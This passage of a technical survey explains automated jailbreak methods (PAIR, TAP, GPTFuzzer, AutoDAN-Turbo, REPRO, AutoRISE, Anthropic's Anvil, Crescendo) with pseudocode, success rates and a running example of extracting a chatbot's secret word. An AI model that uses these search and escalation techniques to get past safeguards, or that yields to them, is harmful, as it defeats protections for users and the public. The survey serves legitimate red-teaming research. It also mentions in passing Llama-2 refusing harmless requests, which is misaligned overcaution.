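      if score counts as success: return prompt
      add critique, prompt, reply and score to history
  return "nothing found"
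```

The streams do not share their histories. PAIR's maximum number of queries is the number of streams times the number of attempts allowed in each. In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, Chao and colleagues used 20 streams of 3 attempts, for a maximum of 60 queries, compared with 90 later.

The critique is a kind of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. It can help the attacker model find a specific change to make to the prompt, even when the target's reply is a bare refusal. But the attacker model infers the critique from the reply and the score, so the critique adds no new evidence about the target and may be wrong.

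Here is an invented stream against the heron chatbot. The attacker model is told that the secret word is the name of a bird, and the judge scores replies on the 1-to-10 scale from the first version of the paper.

| Attempt | Critique | Prompt | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Asks for the secret word to finish a crossword | Refuses | 1 |
| 2 | Mentioning a secret prompted the refusal, so ask about birds in general | Asks for a list of tall wading birds | Lists egrets, storks and cranes | 3 |
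| 3 | The list leaves out a very common bird, so ask about the gap | Quotes the list and asks which common bird is missing | Names the heron | 10 |

The third prompt has to quote the list because the chatbot has no record of writing it.

### How TAP works

TAP uses the same attacker model and the same kind of judge but spends its queries differently. Mehrotra and colleagues arrange the prompts in a tree, in which each prompt carries the history of the attempts that led to it. One round has four steps:

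1. The attacker model writes several rewrites of each prompt at the tips of the tree.
2. An evaluator model checks whether each rewrite still asks for the same information as the original request. The program deletes those that do not, before they cost a query.
3. The program sends the remaining rewrites to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. The search ends if one of them scores 10.
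4. Otherwise, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to a fixed number called the width, and deletes the rest.

```
TAP(behaviour, branches, width, depth)
  tips = one root with an empty history
  repeat up to depth times:
    candidates = for each tip, as many new prompts as branches,
                 written by Attacker(behaviour, history of tip)
    delete candidates that OnTopic(behaviour, prompt) rejects
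    for each remaining candidate:
      reply = Target(prompt)        # no earlier attempts in its context
      score = Judge(behaviour, reply)
      if score is 10: return prompt
      add prompt, reply and score to the candidate's history
    tips = the highest-scoring candidates, up to width
  return "nothing found"
```

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps a fixed number of the best. A single PAIR stream is TAP with one branch and no pruning.

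Suppose TAP attacks the heron chatbot with three branches and a width of two. In the first round, the attacker model writes three prompts, which ask for the secret word as a crossword answer, the secret word in French, and a list of tall wading birds. The evaluator rejects the third prompt because it doesn't ask for the secret word. The chatbot refuses the crossword request, which scores 1, and answers the French one with a hint about birds, which scores 4. TAP keeps both prompts and writes three rewrites of each. If the evaluator rejects two of those six, TAP has produced nine candidates in two rounds but used only six queries.

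In the PAIR stream, however, the bird list led to the secret word. The rule that saves queries by discarding off-topic prompts can also discard an indirect approach that would have worked.

### The most queries each method can make

Mehrotra's team ran TAP with four branches, a width of 10 and a depth of 10. TAP produces 4 candidates in the first round and 16 in the second, of which it keeps 10. It produces 40 in each of the remaining eight rounds.

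| Method | Calculation | Most queries per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, 2023 version | 20 × 3 | 60 |
| PAIR, 2024 version | 30 × 3 | 90 |
| TAP | 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 | 340 |
| TAP without the off-topic check | 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 | 340 |
| TAP without pruning of any kind | 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ | 1,398,100 |

The paper gives a looser limit of 400 queries, calculated as if every round were full. Only the pruning by score keeps the tree from growing exponentially. The off-topic check can greatly reduce the actual number of queries, but it doesn't lower the maximum, since every candidate might pass. On Llama-2-7B, TAP failed on 96% of behaviours and still averaged only 66.4 queries. Failed runs don't stop early, so the check probably removed most of the candidates.

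These query counts leave out calls to the other models. Each target query in TAP also needs a call to the attacker model, an off-topic check and a judgement, so a full run of 340 queries takes 1,360 calls. A full PAIR run of 90 queries takes 270 calls. With GPT-4 as evaluator, TAP cost less than three dollars per behaviour on the commercial models in the original tests.

### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

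In the first PAIR experiments, the attacker model was Vicuna-13B, the judge was GPT-4 and the test set was 50 behaviours from AdvBench. PAIR succeeded on 100% of behaviours against Vicuna itself, 72% against PaLM-2, 62% against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-3.5, but only 10% against Llama-2 and 6% each against Claude 1 and 2. GCG, which had access to the weights, succeeded on 54% against Llama-2.

The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers to successful runs. Against GPT-4, successful runs took 16.6 queries on average, but a failed run uses all 60. Including failures raises the average to about 33, which is how many queries a red team should expect to use on a new behaviour.

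Claims about PAIR's efficiency relative to GCG also need care. The first version of the paper puts the improvement at more than 10,000-fold, while the reprint in the 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* puts it at more than 250-fold. Chao and colleagues also measured running time and found PAIR about 30 times faster, taking 5 minutes to GCG's 150. The speed advantage is smaller partly because each PAIR query requires three models to write text, whereas GCG scores hundreds of suffixes in a batch without generating replies.

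Mehrotra and colleagues then compared PAIR and TAP on the same 50 behaviours, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both. They gave PAIR its original limit of 60 queries. The success rates below are in per cent, and the query averages include failed runs.

| Target | PAIR, GPT-4 verdict | TAP, GPT-4 verdict | PAIR, human verdict | TAP, human verdict | PAIR, mean queries | TAP, mean queries |
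|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 98 | 82 | 84 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 76 | 68 | 80 | 37.7 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 74 | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44 | 84 | 58 | 76 | 47.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 94 | 62 | 88 | 40.3 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24 | 60 | 22 | 42 | 55.0 | 116.2 |

TAP did at least as well as PAIR on every target according to both GPT-4's verdicts and the human labels, but the size of its lead differed between the two. On GPT-4 Turbo, it led by 40 percentage points according to GPT-4 and by 18 according to the human labels. On GPT-4o, its lead was larger according to the human labels. GPT-4's verdicts also determined when each search stopped, so errors in them affected both the searches and the first two columns.

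TAP also had a higher query limit than PAIR, at 340 per behaviour compared with 60. Average query counts don't reflect this difference on most targets because TAP stops early on easy behaviours. On Claude 3 Opus, though, TAP used more than twice as many queries as PAIR, so some of its lead there may come from the extra queries rather than from a better search.

TAP found more prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo than PAIR did, but a larger share of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4 (18 of 22, compared with 24 of TAP's 42). Mehrotra's team suggest that PAIR may succeed only on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model, so its higher transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean that it writes more transferable prompts.

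### What branching, pruning and the critique contribute

Mehrotra's team tested TAP without branching and, separately, without the off-topic check, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. PAIR has neither feature, so its result on the same target completes the four combinations of the two features.

| | Without off-topic check | With off-topic check |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite at a time | 44%, 47.1 queries (PAIR) | 48%, 33.1 queries |
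| Four rewrites at a time | 72%, 55.4 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries (TAP) |

Branching accounts for most of the gain in success, and the off-topic check accounts for most of the reduction in queries. The check also raised the success rate from 72% to 84%, a difference of six behaviours. This is probably because the judge gives its lowest score to both refusals and irrelevant replies, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily. Without the check, off-topic prompts can fill the ten places and displace useful prompts that the target has refused.

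Two differences may explain why TAP's branching works better than PAIR's parallel streams, which also produce many different prompts. In the original PAIR setting, the attacker model writes 20 opening prompts from the same empty history, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of them used nearly identical strategies. TAP requests only four prompts from an empty history. Its later requests include different histories, which strongly affect the attacker model's output. TAP also concentrates its attempts on the highest-scoring branches, while PAIR gives every stream the same number.

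The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table. To make up for the small number of queries in a single chain, the team ran the one-rewrite version 40 times per behaviour and counted the behaviour as a success if any run succeeded. Forty chains of 10 rounds could use 400 queries, but the average was 33.1, even though more than half of the behaviours failed. Most chains therefore seem to have ended early, probably because a chain with one candidate has nothing left once the evaluator rejects it. If so, branching helps partly because the search can continue after the evaluator rejects a candidate. None of these experiments removed the pruning by score, so they do not show how much keeping the best prompts helps.

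The evidence that the written critique helps is mixed. When Chao and colleagues stopped asking for one, PAIR's success rate on PaLM-2 fell from 72% to 56%. Removing the example approaches from the attacker model's instructions lowered the success rate only to 70%, but successful runs took 21.3 queries instead of 14.6. With a simpler attacker prompt that had neither examples nor a critique, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 84% to 82%, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35.0. A search with several branches may depend less on the attacker model's diagnosis, because it can try several changes and keep whichever scores best. But the two experiments used different targets and 50 behaviours each, so the contrast could also be noise.

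Revision contributes less to PAIR than its description as a conversation between two models implies. Chao's team ran streams of up to eight attempts against GPT-3.5 and found that success was most likely on the first or second attempt. The attacker model writes its first prompt before it has any feedback. Much of PAIR's success therefore comes from starting over many times, with one or two revisions each time, which is why its designers chose many short streams.

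### Success rates on newer models

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower success rates for PAIR. The paper tested PAIR on three sets of behaviours and used a classifier from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to judge the results. PAIR succeeded on 23% to 35% of behaviours against Qwen2.5-7B, 20% to 35% against Llama 3.1-8B and only 3% to 5% against GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025.

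Two changes to PAIR make these figures hard to compare with the originals. The attacker model was Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the hand-designed multi-turn methods in the same comparison used GPT-4o to write or plan their attacks. To give the single-message methods roughly similar numbers of target calls, He and colleagues also limited PAIR to five queries per behaviour. PAIR used these to revise one line of attack, whereas its designers recommend many short streams.

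A 4% success rate in five-query runs does not show that GPT-OSS-20B would resist PAIR at its normal budget. If all behaviours were equally hard and all runs independent, 18 such runs, or 90 queries, would succeed at least once on about 52% of behaviours (1 − 0.96¹⁸). The real figure would be lower, since some behaviours are much harder than others and the attacker model repeats itself.

He et al. did not test TAP. Hofer et al. ran it against Qwen3-4B, another model from 2025, but they tested prompt injection rather than requests the model would refuse. All of these targets are small open models, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models of 2026.

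Other recent tables reuse older results for both methods. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, tested their own search on 36 models, including recent ones, but copied the PAIR and TAP figures from the original papers. They warn that those papers used different judges, budgets and model versions. A reader who compares the rows directly could mistake a difference in target model for a better method.

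### The limits of the attacker model's imagination

The design favours readable reframings that GCG cannot find, such as a new setting for the request, a fictional purpose or a less direct wording. These prompts look like ordinary text, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to stop them, and a developer who reads a successful one can often see why it worked. Chao and colleagues argue that such prompts exploit weaknesses that many models share. In their tests, prompts found on Vicuna transferred to PaLM-2 18% of the time, compared with 6% for GCG suffixes, but the rates on GPT-4 were only 6% and 4% respectively.

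The search can find only prompts that the attacker model is able to write and likely to try. It will miss an odd string of tokens that happens to disable refusals, or any idea that the attacker model would never connect with the request. In Chao's experiments, the attacker model wrote more direct and less creative prompts when its instructions contained no examples, which suggests that some of the creativity came from the people who wrote the instructions.

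Longer searches do not reliably widen that range. Chao's team found that PAIR got worse in streams of more than 50 attempts, and they suggest that the attacker model gets stuck in loops. The history can also grow too long for the attacker model to read, so the program has to cut the oldest attempts. The attacker model may then repeat a failed idea because it no longer has a record of trying it.

The attacker model also drifts away from the goal. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the prompts it wrote in PAIR were off-topic, and that leaving them in the history led to more of them. A prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic when the previous prompt was off-topic than when it was on-topic. The score is little help in detecting this drift, because a low score can mean either that the target refused or that the prompt asked for the wrong thing. TAP's off-topic check separates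 the two cases, but it may also delete off-topic prompts that would have led to useful ones.

A capable attacker model doesn't help if it refuses to take part. Chao's team rejected Llama-2 as the attacker model because it often refused even harmless requests. GPT-3.5 outperformed Vicuna on standard benchmarks, but as the attacker against PaLM-2 it succeeded on 58% of behaviours, compared with 72% for Vicuna. The team suggests that Vicuna's weaker safeguards may be one reason, along with its better adherence to the system prompt and required format. A failed PAIR run can therefore reflect the attacker model's safety training as well as the target's.

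PAIR and TAP deliver each prompt as a single message, so even with an ideal attacker model they could not find failures that depend on the target's own earlier replies. Chao's team propose a multi-turn version of PAIR as future work.

Both methods also start again for every behaviour, carrying nothing over from earlier runs. If PAIR finds that asking about a gap in a list defeats the heron chatbot, it still begins its search for the next secret word with an empty history. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that neither method has a systematic way to explore different strategies within a run.

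## Searching for reusable templates, strategies and attack programs: GPTFuzzer and later methods

Unlike PAIR and TAP, GPTFuzzer searches for reusable templates, each with a slot where a program can insert any request. Later methods search for something more general than a template, such as a description of an attack strategy or the program that writes the attacks.

### How GPTFuzzer works

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program's code, then alter that input again to reach more.

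GPTFuzzer begins with a pool of templates that people have written, called seeds. Each round has five steps:

1. The program selects a seed from the pool.
2. A language model alters the seed to make a new template.
3. The program inserts a request into the new template and sends the result to the target.
4. A classifier reads the reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a refusal.
5. If the verdict is 1, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise the program discards it.

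Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT to alter the templates in five ways. "Generate" writes a new scenario in the style of the old one, "crossover" merges two templates, "expand" adds text at the beginning, "shorten" condenses the template, and "rephrase" rewords it.

The classifier is RoBERTa, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on hand-labelled replies. They sent ChatGPT 100 questions in each of 77 human-written templates and trained the classifier on 80% of the 7,700 replies. On the remaining 1,540, it agreed with the human labels 96.2% of the time and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 agreed 92.0% of the time and took nearly an hour and a half. Those replies answered questions that were new to the classifier, but they came from the same templates and target model. The classifier may be less accurate during a search, when the templates are new and the target may be a different model.

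GPTFuzzer uses the same loop as a software fuzzer but a different test for which inputs to keep. A software fuzzer can detect when an input reaches new code, even if nothing crashes. A language model's replies alone don't provide an equivalent signal, so GPTFuzzer keeps any template that succeeds, whether or not it exploits a new weakness.

### How it chooses the next seed

Some seeds produce much better templates than others, but the program can find out which only by trying them. One selection rule that Yu and colleagues tested is UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each seed the score

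score = *r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is the average reward of the templates made from that seed, *n* is the number of times the program has selected it, *N* is the total number of rounds so far and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for seeds that the program has rarely tried.

This example shows one choice among three seeds after 20 rounds, with invented numbers and *c* = 1. The reward is the share of requests on which a new template works.

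| Seed | Times selected | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| B | 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| C | 4 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

The program selects B, although A has the better record. With *c* = 0.5, the bonuses are half as large, and the program selects A, which scores 0.95 to B's 0.90.

Yu and colleagues found that this rule can fixate on the descendants of one early success. Their preferred rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the pool as a tree in which each new template hangs from the seed it came from. The program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score, calculated much as above. Ordinarily it would always continue to the end of a branch, so after each move it has a fixed chance of stopping and using the template it has reached. The program also reduces the reward for templates at the end of long branches.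 If the raw reward is *R* and the path from the root contains *ℓ* nodes, a successful template earns

max(*R* − *αℓ*, *β*),

where *α* is the penalty per node and *β* is a minimum reward. With *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.05, a template that works on 30% of requests earns 0.15 at the end of a three-node path but only 0.05 at the end of a six-node path.

The GPTFuzzer team compared selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 questions. The best single template succeeded on 29% of questions with rotation through the seeds, 37% with random selection, 55% with UCB and 60% with MCTS-Explore. Most of the gain therefore came from favouring seeds that had already worked, and MCTS-Explore's five-question lead over UCB could be chance. Using all five kinds of alteration also helped, since crossover, the best single kind, reached 47%.

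### What changes when a template must work on many requests

In its multi-question mode, GPTFuzzer tries each new template *t* with all *M* requests and gives it the score

*G*(*t*) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *V*(*bⱼ*, *rⱼ*),

where *rⱼ* is the target's reply when the slot contains request *bⱼ*. The classifier still returns only 0 or 1, but the average over 100 requests is a graded signal with steps of 0.01. It is an expensive one. Each template costs 100 queries, so the team's budget of 50,000 queries paid for only 500 templates.

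The score measures how general a template is, not whether it works on a particular request. Suppose a tester has 100 chatbots, each guarding a different secret word. A template that poses as a routine system check might work on 40 of them and score 0.40. The PAIR prompt that asked which common wading bird was missing from a list would work only on the chatbot guarding that bird's name, so it would score about 0.01. GPTFuzzer would add it to the pool, because any score above 0 is enough, but would seldom select it again.

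GPTFuzzer is also unlikely to generate such a prompt. Like GCG, it leaves the request unchanged, so it misses failures that depend on the request's wording. Yu and colleagues add that a developer could block many of its prompts by matching keywords in the unaltered request.

For a developer, a general template is a more serious finding than a single prompt, because someone with no skill can reuse it with any request. But a target that resists every template may still be vulnerable to many prompts that each work for only one request. GPTFuzzer can search for some of these in its single-question mode, which targets one request and stops at the first success.

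### GPTFuzzer's results on the models of 2023

For 46 of the 100 questions, none of the human-written templates had jailbroken Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yu and colleagues ran the single-question mode on those 46, with up to 500 queries for each, and the multi-question mode on all 100. They repeated both with four sets of starting templates.

| Starting templates | Questions solved, of 46 | Mean queries | Best template, all 100 | Best five in turn, all 100 |
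|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 177.5 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 105.6 | 47% | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 | 22.5 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 358.9 | 53% | 93% |

The average of 22.5 queries overstates efficiency because it leaves out the 7,700 queries needed to identify the five most successful templates. Spread over the 46 questions, those would add about 167 queries per question.

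The last row is more surprising because templates that had failed on every question were nearly as good a starting point as the full set when the budget was large. Yu and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's developers may have trained it against those particular templates while leaving the underlying techniques effective.

The multi-question results are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best templates on the same 100 questions it used to report them. In a separate experiment, the team searched for templates that worked on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, then tested the best five on 100 new questions and on models outside the search. At least one of the five succeeded on 100% of the questions with ChatGPT, about 95% with PaLM 2, 90% with Claude 2 and just over 60% with both Bard and GPT-4. On the commercial models, a set of five human-written templates came second,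 ahead of GCG.

These results are from 2023 and don't show how well the method would work on current models. Yu and colleagues noted that the templates GPTFuzzer generates often share expressions and structures with its seeds, so the search rarely produces a new pattern of attack. This was the limitation that mattered most for later research.

### Grids of prompts and libraries of strategies

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) makes variety part of the search. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes it as a form of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that fills a grid with candidates. The tester chooses the features that define the grid, and each combination of feature values is a cell. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell and replaces it if it scores higher.

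For chatbots with secret words, the rows of a grid might be kinds of secret (birds, tools, cities) and the columns kinds of disguise (a crossword, a translation exercise, a story). The best crossword prompt about tools stays in the grid even if every story prompt scores higher, whereas GPTFuzzer would concentrate on the successful story prompts. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, a run produces a collection of different attacks rather than one very good attack. But the grid guarantees variety only in the features that the tester thought to include. For example, the search could fill the grid with single messages in English and never try another language.

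AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu and colleagues, 2024) stores strategies instead of finished prompts. It discovers strategies while it attacks, describes them in ordinary language in a library, and draws on the library in later attempts. After the heron attack, such a library could record the strategy of asking which item is missing from a list, without mentioning birds. For "trombone", the attacker model could then ask which common brass instrument was missing from a list. A strategy can therefore carry over to a new request when a template with fixed wording can't.

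Alotaibi and Ahmed report success rates of 37% to 98% for AutoDAN-Turbo, depending on the target, with a maximum of 97.6% on HarmBench. A strategy is more flexible than a ready-to-send template, but it needs an attacker model that can turn it into a good prompt. An attack may therefore fail because the strategy is weak or because the attacker model wrote the prompt badly.

### Several goals at once: REPRO

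REPRO, Alotaibi and Ahmed's own method, keeps a population of prompts and a library of strategies for altering them. After each failed attempt, it sorts the target's refusal into one of six types and looks for strategies that suit that type. It ranks strategies by past success and relevance to the latest failures, with a UCB-like bonus for those it has rarely tried. It can also combine prompts from different families of strategies. When the library lacks a needed strategy, a language model writes one. The library has grown this way from 37 hand-written strategies to 58, and new runs start with the additions.

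REPRO is designed to find prompts that succeed on as many behaviours as possible, keep working under different system prompts, contain few words that a filter would recognise, and are short. The program searches for the Pareto front, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on one goal without losing on another, rather than adding the four goals into one score. Suppose three prompts succeed on 80%, 60% and 50% of behaviours and are 200, 40 and 90 tokens long. The first two are on the front because the first is more successful and the second is shorter. The third is not, because the second beats it on both goals.

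This part of the method remains untested, because Alotaibi and Ahmed measure only attack success, under one system prompt, and report no Pareto front. In the experiment meant to isolate the effect of sorting the refusals, they found no measurable benefit. None of the four goals rewards finding different kinds of failure, so a population whose prompts all used the same trick could score perfectly on every one.

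Alotaibi and Ahmed report a 100% success rate on all 36 target models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a sample covering five of the models, the median was 24 queries per behaviour. As in PAIR, the same judge guides the search, stops it and produces the published success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this and present the results as a catalogue rather than a ranking. Even if every verdict is right, a 100% rate on every model can't show which is hardest to attack.

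### A coding agent that edits the attack program: AutoRISE

In all these methods, researchers write the search program, which doesn't change during the search. Gautam and colleagues' AutoRISE lets an AI coding agent rewrite that program. The agent edits the code, runs it and checks the score, as the agents in *Claudini* did to redesign gradient attacks, but it needs only the target's text output.

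The agent, Claude Code, can change only one file, which contains the attack techniques and the rules for combining them and choosing which to use on which target. In each cycle, the agent reads the previous cycle's results, writes down a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, and edits the file. A separate program that the agent can't change then runs the new version for 300 seconds. Three language models from different companies decide by majority vote whether each reply is a jailbreak. If the overall score rises, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

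The score is

*S* = 0.6*r* + 0.1*d* + 0.1*n* + 0.1*h* + 0.1*m*,

where

- *r* is the share of attempts that succeed;
- *d* is the average dissimilarity between pairs of prompts;
- *n* is the share of prompts that differ enough from those of the last three cycles;
- *h* is the share of harm categories with at least three successes;
- *m* is the share of target models with at least one success.

Raising the success rate by ten percentage points adds 0.06 to the score. Covering seven of the eight harm categories instead of four adds 0.0375, so an edit that covers three more categories but lowers the success rate by five points (a loss of 0.03) would still be kept.

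Gautam and colleagues tested whether freedom to rewrite the program matters by running three agents against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The first could change only numerical settings, the second could also add techniques written as text (much like AutoDAN-Turbo's library), and the third could change anything in the file. Their average success rates over the last 13 cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%, but the second and third agents did almost equally well in their best single cycles, at 83% and 85%. The main advantage of unrestricted editing was that the agent kept finding prompts that were both new and successful, while each technique that the second agent added restored novelty for only one or two cycles.

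The result that Gautam and colleagues emphasise is a gain of 17.0 percentage points over the strongest baseline on held-out models, which the agent never attacked during the search. They collected successful prompts from a run against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, kept 200 of the most harmful, and sent them unchanged to five other models. The strongest baseline was JBDistill-Bench, a published set of attack prompts. These are the success rates in per cent:

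| Held-out model | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 37.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 40.0 | 23.0 |

Much of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of a model that the agent had attacked. Without it, the lead shrinks to 8.5 points (28.0% against 19.5%). The experiment also compared fixed sets of prompts. The AutoDAN-Turbo baseline, for example, averaged 13.6%, but Gautam and colleagues replayed its prompts without letting the method adapt to each target. The results show that AutoRISE's prompts transfer better on average than existing sets, but not that AutoRISE would beat AutoDAN-Turbo, PAIR or TAP if each could search against the same model.

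In a second run, the agent attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, on which the starting techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The 200 prompts from that run succeeded in 12.2% of attempts on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. The two runs together cost $116.

### Anthropic's Anvil

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, in which outside testers look for jailbreaks. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard its models against requests about biological weapons. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the system found a better jailbreak than the best human submission, and in the other it matched it. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

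The following month, Anthropic published more details and called the system Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on that announcement, reports that Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, and each session then revises its requests based on the target's replies, often over several turns. Anvil therefore searches for strategies but can deliver them in live conversations.

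Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous best system on a similar budget. The older system had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. An outside attacker wouldn't normally see those scores, so some of the improvement may depend on developer access. As in PAIR, results also depended on the attacker model, and stronger versions of Claude succeeded more often. When Anthropic left the attacker's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions.

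### High success rates and wide coverage

A search can raise its success rate by repeating whatever works. Suppose one program makes 100 attempts on a set of secret-word chatbots, all with the same crossword trick, and 90 succeed. Another program tries ten different tricks ten times each. Seven of them work half the time and the rest never work, for a total of 35 successes. The first program has the higher success rate, 90% compared with 35%, but it has found only one weakness. The second has found seven, which is more useful to a developer who wants to fix them.

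Counting weaknesses is harder in practice, because nobody has an agreed way to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same one. Researchers use substitutes. A grid like Rainbow Teaming's allows them to count the filled cells. AutoRISE converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

*d* = 1 − the average of cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*) over all pairs of prompts,

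where *eᵢ* is the embedding of prompt *i*. It counts a prompt as new if its cosine similarity to every recent prompt is below 0.85. Other researchers sort successful attacks into clusters and count those.

All of these measure how different the attacks look or how many subjects they cover. A crossword about a bird and a crossword about a tool fall into different cells and may have quite different embeddings, although one fix might stop both. AutoRISE's score gives a weight of 40% to diversity, novelty and coverage, yet most of its jailbreaks came from a few techniques. Three of the starting techniques produced 90% of the jailbreaks in the first run, and two techniques that the agent had invented, one based on a cipher and the other on a long series of harmless examples, produced 97% in the second. A more direct test of whether two attacks differ would be to train the target against one and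 see whether the other still works, but doing this for every pair would be slow and expensive.

A better search can improve both success rate and coverage. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes Adaptive Instruction Composition, a method from researchers at Capital One that combines harmful requests with known jailbreak tactics. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combines the same ingredients at random. The newer method learns which combinations are likely to succeed, and one setting controls whether it concentrates on those or explores more widely. Across 10,000 attempts on each of three open models, it more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate and found a wider range of successful requests. Both could improve because random sampling wastes so many attempts. The attack categories it found were already in its source data, so it covered known weaknesses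 more efficiently but didn't discover new kinds.

Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers provides the clearest evidence of a gap between the two goals. According to 智东西, researchers sampled attacks from both sides, and Claude grouped them into 54 kinds of strategy. The humans used 48 of these and Anvil used 36, with 30 used by both. Yet Anvil found the stronger jailbreak in nearly every contest, and it had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies.

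The strategies that only humans used were weaker, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil may have tried some of the human-only strategies and abandoned them, or the samples may have missed them. The counts also depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies. But an attack that is weak against one version of a classifier can become strong against the next, and a team that relied on Anvil alone would have had no record of a third of the strategies in this comparison.

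## Steering a live conversation: Crescendo, Sequence of Context and trained attackers

Crescendo, Sequence of Context and a newer group of trained attackers all hold live conversations with the target, but they use its answers very differently. Crescendo's attacker model reads every reply. Sequence of Context reduces each reply to a yes-or-no verdict. SEMA, one of the trained attackers, writes all its messages in advance, without seeing any replies.

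### How Crescendo escalates

A Crescendo conversation opens with a harmless question on a subject related to the behaviour. Each later message asks for a little more and refers back to what the target just wrote, so the user rarely has to name the forbidden thing. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique from psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

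The Crescendo paper examined how earlier messages affect compliance in one short conversation with Llama-2-70B. The goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message asked for a short history of swearing, the second for a history of that word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". The paper measured success by the probability that the model would begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal.

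| Messages sent | Success on the last message |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| First, second and third | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word instead of saying "it" | Under 1% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the user or the target supplies the forbidden word, yet the probability of success falls from near certainty to almost nothing. The team also fed in the target's last reply one sentence at a time. The probability rose as the reply grew longer, except when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the accumulated text. However, these results come from one conversation with one model, and the first word of a reply only weakly predicts the rest, as the GCG results showed.

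### Crescendomation and the removal of refused turns

Russinovich's team first ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven systems, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, including two in which an output filter intervened afterwards. They then built Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 writes the messages, using instructions that describe the method and include examples of successful conversations.

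```
Crescendomation(behaviour, runs, rounds)
  repeat for each run:
    target history, attacker history = empty
    repeat up to rounds times:
      question, summary of last reply =
          Attacker(behaviour, attacker history, last reply)
      reply = Target(target history, question)
      add question to attacker history
      if reply is a refusal and fewer than 10 removals so far:
        mark question as refused in attacker history
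        go to next round            # target history stays as it was
      add question and reply to target history
      add Judge(behaviour, reply) and summary to attacker history
```

GPT-4 also serves as three judges. The main judge returns a yes-or-no verdict, a percentage for how fully the reply accomplishes the task, and an explanation. It sometimes marked a reply as unsuccessful because the content was unsafe, even while acknowledging that the reply had done what the task required. A secondary judge therefore reads the explanation and can reverse the verdict. The refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a filter blocked the exchange.

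Here is an invented run against the heron chatbot:

| Query | Message | Reply | Assessment | Turns in the chatbot's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how word-guessing games work | Explains that one player gives clues to a secret word | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | Asks for a clue of that kind to the chatbot's own word | Writes that it stands very still in shallow water | 30% | 2 |
| 3 | Asks for the word's first letter | Refuses | Refusal | 2 |
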